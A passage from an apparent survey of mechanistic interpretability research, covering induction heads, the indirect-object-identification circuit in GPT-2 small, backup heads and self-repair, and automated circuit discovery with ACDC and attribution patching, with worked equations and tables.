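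In the corrected figure, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues report that the error affected only this figure, so it doesn't change the attention patterns, the random-token test or the eigenvalue check.

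The correction makes the discovery of induction heads less clearly a success for theory, because the measure of composition that led researchers to them was meant to be general but was accidentally specialised for them. The correct version would still have shown the link to the previous-token head, but nobody knows whether the researchers would have picked it out as easily among the other links.

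### Prefix matching and the evidence from training

Weights become much harder to analyse once a model has MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

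The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Luger and colleagues describe it as the same average as their induction score, computed on repeated random strings instead of ordinary text. If a block of $T$ tokens occurs twice, with positions numbered from 1, the score amounts to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\;i-T+1}$$

A perfect induction head would score 1. The test uses random tokens because a simpler head could pass on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to any earlier token that would plausibly come next. Such a head would fail on random text, where no continuation is more plausible than another.

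Olsson and colleagues used the score to follow induction heads through training in 34 transformers. They compared it with in-context learning, which they measured as how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. (A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 on average.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and in-context learning stayed weak.

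Two changes that happen together can share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing gives every head the one-token shift without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is strong evidence that the shift in the keys is what the ordinary one-layer models lacked. But only someone who already understood the mechanism would think of this experiment, since it alters exactly the part that the earlier analysis had identified.

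Ablation gave the most direct evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no ablations for their largest models, and for some of these they had only about 15 snapshots from training. Their broader proposal, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, therefore rests mainly on correlation. As they acknowledge, the models may have learned to compose layers in general when induction heads formed, which would have enabled other mechanisms at the same time.

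### Fuzzy induction

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that the heads could do more than copy literally. A head might match something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token, then predict something similar to what followed it, as in translation. Luger and colleagues later examined one such head in Claude 3.5 Haiku feature by feature and found that only half of this description applied.

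In a text with rhyming lines, the head attended from "gleam", which had not appeared earlier, to the line break after "dream". In literal induction, the QK attributions would pair a query feature for some token with a key feature for "the token after" it. Here the main query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. As in an ordinary induction head, the OV attributions linked a feature for a line break at the attended position to a feature for predicting a line break.

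This head therefore matches loosely in its QK circuit but copies literally. The model predicts a new line after "gleam" because an earlier word that rhymes with it was followed by a new line. Luger and colleagues found heads that match on other relations, including antonyms, kinship terms (such as "aunt" with "uncle") and the first items of two lists. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, heads in early layers often copy after literal matches, while heads that match more loosely appear in the middle layers.

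A patching experiment could confirm that the attention depends on rhyme by replacing "dream" with a word that ends in another sound. If the researcher replaced it with "stream", the attention would probably remain, and the earlier word might seem not to matter. The researcher has to suspect that sound is involved to choose the right replacement.

### What generic methods would show

No experiment can settle whether patching would have found induction heads, because anyone who patches them today knows what to look for. But we understand the mechanism well enough to work out what each method would return in the simple two-layer case. Suppose a researcher studies "Mr Dursley was … Mrs Durs" and measures the logit of "ley".

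The most general approach is to patch the whole residual stream at one position and layer at a time. If the researcher corrupts the prompt by changing the first "ley" to another ending, this sweep will show that the token's identity matters at its own position until the second layer and at the last position afterwards. As with the Colosseum prompt, the sweep would show that the information moved, but not how the model found the token. It would not show the one-token shift either.

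The researcher would learn more by changing the first "urs" and leaving "ley" alone. Patching would then show that information about "urs" matters at its own position before the first layer and at the position of "ley" after it, which reveals the shift without any knowledge of heads. However, few people would think to corrupt a token that the model does not copy, and the result still does not establish the matching rule. The information about "urs" might matter because the model compares it with the current token, or only because "urs" tends to precede "ley". To separate these explanations, the researcher could replace both copies of "urs" with the same unrelated token. If the model uses the matching rule, it should still predict "ley".

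Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, gives an example of what an architecture-blind method can detect. He took texts made of 64 random tokens repeated, shrank the embedding of one token by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest response near the repetition came 64 positions later, at the second copy of the same token. The peak then moved to 63 positions later, where the model has to predict that token, mostly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26. GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar shift.

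Luick's method shows that the models copy the next token and roughly at what depth this behaviour emerges, even in models too large for Elhage and colleagues' full analysis. Attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the signal in Gemma, so explanations that involve only attention may be incomplete. But a response at 63 positions shows the result of a successful search, and the method does not separate the search from the copying. Luick also chose repeated random tokens because earlier work had established induction, and he did not test the method on natural text.

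Removing heads one at a time would probably identify both the previous-token head and the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' ablations support this for the induction heads, but if several of them do the same job, removing any one might have little effect. Effect sizes alone also would not show that the induction heads' keys depend on the previous-token head's output. Patching only the keys of the second-layer heads would show this, but that experiment already uses the structure of attention.

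Patching single heads can also distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, which prefix matching on random tokens was not designed to do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, researchers patch a head's output into a new text. If the model becomes more likely to produce the next copied token, the head does some kind of copying. If the token after that also becomes more likely, the head probably carries a representation of the whole word. The test doesn't explain how either kind of head locates the text it copies from.

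A probe trained to name the previous token would probably succeed on the residual stream after the first layer, because the previous-token head has written that information there. The researcher would learn that each position contains information about the token before it, but not that a later head uses this information as a key. The same probe might well succeed in a one-layer model, since Elhage and colleagues found a head in such a model that attends to either the current or the previous token. Ordinary one-layer models can't perform this kind of induction, so high probe accuracy would be poor evidence for the mechanism.

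All these experiments require someone to think of using a repeated phrase. Elhage and colleagues had a reason to, because they had seen heads attend to the token that was about to recur. Olsson and colleagues later followed a generic route to the same idea. They compared a model's predictions on the Harry Potter passage before and after the jump in in-context learning, and most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The model became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

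That comparison requires only the losses on individual tokens and two snapshots from training. A researcher who had never looked inside an attention layer could have made it, then built repeated texts and removed heads until the behaviour stopped. Generic methods would therefore plausibly have found the induction heads. The shifted key and the comparison between tokens would have been harder to find, because each needs a prompt or an intervention designed around a guess. Both judgements are conjecture. Olsson and colleagues already knew about induction when they examined the losses, so their comparison of losses shows that the evidence was available but does not show that anyone without that knowledge would have recognised it.

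### What patching revealed about the simple account

Several attention-specific checks supported the two-head explanation, but none measured how much of the heads' behaviour it accounted for. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to measure this. The method treats an explanation as a list of activations that should not matter. Researchers replace those activations with values from another text, and if the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

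*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens after which induction tends to help, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. An explanation could therefore recover up to 0.053, the part of the performance that depended on these heads.

According to the simple account, the queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and the keys come from the previous-token head alone. When the researchers replaced everything else, the model recovered only 35% of the difference. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. They then revised the account several times:

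| Information the induction heads may use | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, using their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token unchanged | 91% |
| Treats those three heads as attending only to the current token, and averages the previous-token head's attention again | 86% |
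| Adds a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

The drop from 91% to 86% was deliberate, because the version that recovered 91% left several heads running as normal and so was less specific about how they work.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested the account on a model of the same design with a stricter measure. It covered every token of ordinary text and used the absolute change in loss on each one, so improvements on some tokens could not cancel damage on others. The simple account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised this to 48.6%, and matching on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

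To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were names that had appeared before, such as "Newport", in places where induction was not clearly responsible. They concluded that one of the two heads also uses a cruder mechanism, which they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur in general, whatever the current token is, and copies them. When they included parroting, the account explained 73.5%.

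The two studies' percentages are not comparable because the studies use different measures and select tokens differently. But both show that the simple account leaves out most of what these heads contribute, even in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The basic mechanism still holds, since every refined version of the account includes the previous-token head and the shifted key. The causal scrubbing researchers asked some of the people behind the induction-heads paper to guess the recovery in advance, and their guesses were roughly right. The corrected composition figure also points to one thing the simple account omits, the head that attends to the last several tokens.

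Patching measured how much the earlier hypotheses left unexplained, and their failures guided the search for what was missing. But the new hypotheses mostly came from looking at attention. The causal scrubbing researchers identified the induction heads by reading attention patterns on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", and the previous-token head by reading patterns on a short piece of web text. They also saw from attention patterns that some first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say they relied on visual inspection and domain knowledge to build their hypotheses. Both tests also used knowledge of the architecture, because they replaced the inputs to queries, keys and values separately.

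## Name-mover heads and attribution to single heads

Researchers found name-mover heads differently from induction heads. Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour of GPT-2 small and patched backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. They examined the heads in each group only after patching had identified the group, so their study shows fairly directly what patching can reveal on its own and where attention analysis is also needed.

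### The task and its measure

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is to choose the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Wang and colleagues generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, then measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

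The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference excludes those words. A component that raises both names' logits by the same amount does not change the logit difference.

### Direct logit attribution

The final residual stream is a sum of outputs from all the layers, so the logit difference is a sum too, as long as the final layer normalisation uses a fixed factor. Direct logit attribution computes each component's term in that sum. Write $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ for the rows of the unembedding matrix that produce the logits of the two names. A head's direct contribution at the last position is

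$$c_h = (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot h(x)_{\text{end}} = \sum_j A_{\text{end},j}\,(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j$$

This is the logit lens applied to one head, keeping only the two names.

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", and adds 5 logits to a name for each unit of attention to it. The head adds 3.5 to "Mary" and 0.5 to "John", so it contributes 3.0 to the logit difference. A second head with attention of 0.4 and 0.1 that adds 10 logits per unit would also contribute 3.0. The first head attends more selectively and the second writes more strongly, but their attribution scores are the same. A third head that gave 0.4 to each name would score zero, however well it copied.

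The technique also works on other outputs. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid. One head attends to digits in the middle columns, and its output lowers the logit of any digit that a column already contains. Ablation supported this interpretation. For a head covering columns 4 to 6, the suppression was 1.43 logits on the target cells and −0.17 on controls.

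Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. A head that only changes where a later head attends may contribute nothing directly to the logits and still be essential.

### From the output back to the name movers

Wang and colleagues needed a method that could follow indirect effects without mixing them up, so they developed path patching. It tests how one head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or the queries of a later head:

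1. Run the model on an original sentence and on a corrupted one, in which three unrelated names replace the original names, and save both sets of activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held at its original output. Save the value that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence a last time, replacing only the receiver with that saved value, and measure the logit difference.

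The change cannot travel through any other head in the second step because those heads are fixed. But the model recomputes its MLP layers, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) lowered the logit difference the most. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct answer.

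The first three heads seem to copy the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. At the final "to", the heads gave the correct name an average of 0.59 of their attention. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name, with a correlation above 0.81. That result covers only the two names in each sentence, so the researchers also tested copying in general. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five outputs. The name was in the top five for more than 95% of names tested, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

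The score does not depend on where the head attends, so it separates copying from choosing, which direct logit attribution cannot do.

### Why they attend to the right name

A head that copies any name would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the output "Mary" must depend on where the heads attend. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot reflect the later repetition of "John", so the heads must attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John" because of the query at "to".

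Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads with a large effect: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads because they steer the name movers' attention away from the subject (S), "John".

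The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Using random names removed the information about which name to avoid. Swapping the two names in the first clause reversed the information about which position to avoid. The logit differences were:

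| Signal about the name | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 in every row, while reversing the name signal lowers it by about 2. The effects are nearly additive, and the logit difference is roughly $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 for an intact position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed name signal. The average error of this formula is 7% of the original value. The model's choice of name therefore depends mainly on avoiding a position in the sentence and less on avoiding a particular name.

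The S-inhibition heads never attend to that place, so other heads must supply the information. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, the duplicate-token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two attend to the token after it and pass the usual induction tests on repeated random tokens. Changing the position signal in the four heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but not their positions caused less than 8%.

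The induction heads normally help predict the token they attend to, but in this task the later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". A researcher who inferred their role from their behaviour on random text would have misidentified what they do here.

The steps differ in how much they require a method to know about the model:

| Step | Result | Components the method must separate |
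|---|---|---|
| Patch paths to the output | Three heads favour the correct name and two oppose it | Heads |
| Read attention patterns | The three heads attend mainly to the correct name | Each head's attention weights |
| Compute copy scores | They copy over 95% of names | Value and output weights |
| Patch paths into the name movers' queries | Four S-inhibition heads | Queries |
| Patch in altered names and positions | Position matters more than the name | Heads |
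| Patch paths into the S-inhibition heads' values | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Values |

A method that measures only whole layers could not take any of these steps as described. It would probably show information about the repeated name reaching the last position around layers 7 and 8, and information about the correct name reaching it in layers 9 and 10. But in layer 10, the harmful effect of head 10.7 would partly cancel the helpful effect of head 10.0.

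### How much the circuit covers

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. They also tested a smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads, and its logit difference was closer to the model's (0.1 away, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit). Matching the model's performance is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit is complete.

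A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. Their results stayed close when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

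The circuit also leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that write the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their output and made up most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

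Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. By their own account, the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. The researchers suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

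Self-repair also occurs outside these sentences. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single heads from several models on ordinary text and examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest. If nothing compensated, removing a head that adds 2 to a logit should lower that logit by 2. For many heads in later layers, the logit changed noticeably but by less than the direct effect, so the repair was incomplete.

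Direct attribution and ablation can disagree about a head without either being wrong, because attribution measures what the head contributes while the model is intact, and ablation measures how much worse the model does without the head.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On their sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs during the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that their response helps keep the answer correct. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

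An ideal backup does nothing while the name movers are working, so removing it from the intact model has no effect. The same is true of an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on one head at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two. Their own score compares a head's effect before and after removing a chosen set $S$, here the name movers:

$$\text{score}(u) = E\left(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - E\left(z - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

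The vector $z$ holds the intact model's logits, a subscript lists the removed heads, and $E$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens that the model gave high probability. The score is high when removing head $u$ has no effect while the name movers are in place but a large effect once they are removed.

The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and chance is 50%. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The ranking then did no better than chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

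Finding backups this way requires separating heads but not queries, keys or values, so it counts in favour of the more generic methods. But the researcher has to supply the name movers first, and cannot tell from the score what a backup does.

The intact model may also have heads that could help but normally attend elsewhere. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) ran the name task on EuroLLM 1.7B, forcing single heads to put 0.99 of their attention on a chosen token. The best change raised the logit difference by more than 57%. Forcing heads that already attended strongly to the chosen token generally brought no improvement. This is partly expected, because a head already near 0.99 has little room to change. The result therefore does not show that those heads are unimportant.

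### Heads that oppose or share the answer

The two heads that lower the correct name's logit have nearly the same properties as the name movers, with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues recomputed the copy score with a negated OV matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later explained head 10.7 as copy suppression. With the name movers removed, 10.7 has less to suppress, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment it began to raise the correct name's logit slightly.

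Two heads can also divide a task so that neither gives the answer alone. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names. For example, after "John Mary Mary", the model should answer "John". A one-layer model with one head put about half its probability on each of the two names, while a one-layer model with two heads answered every sequence correctly. The first head's output mostly raised the scores of both names, and the second's mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the other's.

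For example, suppose the first head adds 2 to the logits of both names, and the second adds 2 to the correct name and subtracts 2 from the wrong one. The logit difference is 4, and it is attributed entirely to the second head. But if the six names are the only options, removing the first head would reduce the correct name's probability from 92% to 64%, because its logit would fall relative to those of the other four names. The logit difference misses this effect because it compares only two names.

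Adhikari notes that the division of labour is not perfect, since the second head also raises both names to some extent. The toy model also differs greatly from GPT-2, with a fixed template and no MLP layers, but it shows that the task doesn't require a long chain of heads. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because the model has to use the same heads for many other tasks.

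### Several functions inside one head

Even when credit to a head is correct, the head may be too coarse a unit. *Beyond Components* applies singular value decomposition to a head's QK matrix, which turns the attention score into a sum of simple parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot a_k)(b_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each part $k$ compares one direction $a_k$ in the query position's vector with one direction $b_k$ in the key position's vector, and $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. The researchers also fold the bias terms into the matrix. A head in GPT-2 small has about 64 such parts. The researchers applied the same decomposition to OV matrices and MLP layers, then trained a mask to keep as few parts as possible while preserving the model's predictions on the name task. The mask kept about 9% of the parts. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70, and the masked model gave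 the same answer as the original in 77% of cases.

Three parts of name mover 9.6 had a recognisable pattern:

| Part of the QK matrix | Tokens it favours | Measured values |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | The first token in the text | 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens |
| 7th | Names and other entities, over actions | +3.52 for entities, −4.44 for words such as "went" |
| 28th | Names, often more on first mention | 5.22 for the first "Kevin", 2.07 for the second |

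The paper describes these as independent computations within one head, but they could instead all serve one role. The first could provide a resting position, as many heads have, and the other two both steer the head towards names, as a name mover requires. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established what each part causes. Their mask shows that a small set of parts is nearly enough to reproduce the output, but nothing in singular value decomposition ensures that it divides a head by function.

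Head 10.2 is a clearer case of unrelated functions. Wang and colleagues classed it as a backup name mover, which describes what it does on one task after researchers remove three other heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* confirmed that it has two other roles, copying digits from earlier in a text and completing web addresses.

Heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and the same paper found that they need different amounts of matching text. The researchers took real passages in which at least two consecutive tokens matched an earlier occurrence and changed them so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave", only one token matches because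 different tokens come before the two mentions of "John". That may be why Wang and colleagues' circuit includes 5.5 but not 5.1.

### The position signal and the word "and"

Wang and colleagues left open what the position signal consists of. Adding text at the start of the sentence shifted both mentions of the subject without changing the distance between them, and the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57). They ruled out absolute position and expected the signal to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions.

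*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found a different answer by replacing the output of attention layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, with a sum of features and an error term, then removing the features one at a time. Removing any one of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to a repeated token whose earlier occurrence had come just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal depends on which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared.

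They tested the idea by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject, using two kinds of altered sentence. On their scale, the intact model scores 100% and the model without those outputs scores 0%.

| Change to the sentence | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions, with the order around "and" unchanged | 93% |
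| "and" replaced with "alongside" | 43% |

The first change altered the distance between the mentions, so the signal cannot depend mainly on distance. The second change rules out a simple count, such as "the second name in the sentence", because the names stayed in the same order. The remaining 43% suggests that the signal does not depend only on "and", perhaps because "alongside" also joins two names. Ge and colleagues had independently found features related to "and" in the same task.

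The earlier study could hardly have found this, because all its templates join the two names with "and". Swapping the names always changed both their position and their side of "and". The attention patterns did contain a hint. In "John and Mary went", the token after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head at the second "John" attends to "and". In "Mary and John went", it attends to "went". Wang and colleagues described these heads by the position they attend to, and that description is the same in both cases.

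The discovery relied on both generic and attention-specific methods. Sparse autoencoders can be trained on almost any activations, and the final test patched whole attention layers without separating heads. But the researchers knew which layers and position to examine because Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit through heads and their values.

### What head-level patching would have found alone

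Patching over heads found the name movers, so much of what a generic method would reveal about them is already known. Head-level patching would probably also find the S-inhibition heads, since the output depends on them. Path patching from one whole head to another could show that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers. But it could not show whether they change what the name movers copy or where the name movers attend, because a head's values and queries both affect its output. Separating those possibilities requires patching the queries on their own or reading the attention weights.

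Patching comes closer to detecting copying. A researcher could take a name mover's output from a sentence where the correct answer is "Alice" and patch it into the sentence about Mary. If the model then favoured "Alice", and similar swaps worked for other names, this would clearly show that the head carries the correct name to the output. But a head that computed the answer itself would produce the same result. The copy score rules that out by showing that the head writes whichever name it attends to, whether or not that name is correct.

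Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as one saying that Mary had a good day, before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name, John, instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, with enough effort.

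## What automated patching, gradients and probes recover on their own

Wang and colleagues traced the name task by hand, deciding after each experiment which paths to patch next. Other researchers have since automated that search, first by running the patching experiments in a fixed order and later by estimating their results from gradients. How generic these searches are depends on the units they search over.

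### How ACDC prunes a graph

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, treats a model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. The user supplies prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then does the following:

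1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Visit the nodes in order, starting at the output and working back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run. The sender's other edges stay as they are.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new ones. If it has grown by less than $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
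5. Repeat for every edge. The edges that survive are the circuit.

With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the graph that remains at some point in the search, the edge from $w$ to $v$ goes if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Each decision ACDC makes depends on its earlier ones. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough. Removing the first has no effect, so ACDC drops it. The second is then essential, so it stays. If ACDC visited them in the other order, it would keep the first head instead. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of visits affected their results on induction.

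The user also chooses the nodes, and this choice supplies most of the knowledge about attention. GPT-2 small's graph has 325 edges if its nodes are whole attention layers, whole MLP layers, the embeddings and the output. Splitting the attention layers into heads gives 11,611 edges. Separating each head's query, key and value inputs gives 32,923, the size of the graph that Conmy and colleagues searched in some of their runs on the name task. About 99% of those edges exist only because someone had already split attention into heads and their inputs. An edge into a head's query shows that the sender affects where the head attends, and a search over whole layers can't return such an edge.

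### What ACDC recovered in 2023

On the name task, the circuit that Conmy and colleagues show contains nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. Nine random heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would include fewer than two of the 26 on average. The run that found this circuit used 50 sentences from a single template and took eight minutes on one GPU. It treated each head as a whole, while other runs split heads into queries, keys and values.

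The nine heads include name movers and S-inhibition heads, but not the two negative heads that lower the correct name's logit. ACDC recovered the negative heads only at a much lower threshold, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not recover the negative heads at any threshold. Removing a head that hurts performance improves the logit difference, so a search for the highest score discards the head.

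The second test, Greater-Than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the published circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on induction in the same kind of two-layer model that the path-patching study of induction heads used. ACDC recovered both induction heads and the previous-token head. But they had filtered the texts so that each contained a repeated pair of tokens, and they measured predictions only where the second token of the pair recurred, so they had identified the behaviour before the search began. As with patching by hand, an edge into an induction head's keys could reveal that the heads compose, but not the rule the induction head uses to match tokens.

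The corrupted values made a large difference. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Values from corrupted prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Reversing a list | 0.20 | 1.00 |
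| Computing proportions in a list | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The last two rows concern small transformers compiled from known programs, so their true circuits are certain. For the other three tasks, the "known" circuit is the one earlier researchers reported, which may contain mistakes. In the compiled models, Conmy and colleagues also had to randomise the position embeddings in the corrupted runs, because otherwise ACDC missed every component that depends only on position. Patching the query fails in the Nobel circuit for the same reason.

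People still had to identify what each component did. In a later project on sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", ACDC found a circuit for predicting "he". The researchers then examined attention patterns to check that two of the circuit's heads attend to the name and two later heads attend to "is".

### Gradients and the saturated softmax

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Even patching single components becomes impractical in a large model, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, illustrate with Chinchilla 70B. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, that model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $n$ is an activation and $L$ is the metric, the estimate is

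$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

The patch's estimated effect is the product of how far it would move the activation and how sensitive the metric is to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide both factors for every component. The estimate is accurate when the rest of the model responds roughly in proportion to the change, but attention often doesn't respond that way.

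Take a head that attends to one of two keys. The first has a score of $s$ and the second a score of 0, so the softmax gives the first key a weight of $A = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, with slope $A(1-A)$. On the clean prompt $s$ is 8, and a patch lowers it to −2:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the patch | $1/(1+e^{-8})$ | 0.9997 |
| Slope before the patch | $0.9997 \times 0.0003$ | 0.00034 |
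| Change the gradient predicts | $-10 \times 0.00034$ | −0.003 |
| Weight after the patch | $1/(1+e^{2})$ | 0.12 |
| True change | $0.12 - 0.9997$ | −0.88 |

The patch moves nearly all the attention to the other key, but the estimate shows almost no change. The softmax is saturated, because the first key's score is so far ahead that small changes in it barely affect the attention. The estimate is therefore least accurate for heads that put nearly all their attention on one key. Starting from the corrupted prompt would work better here, since the slope at −2 gives a predicted change of 1.05 in the other direction. But this would also fail if the patch lowered the score to −8, where the curve is just as flat.

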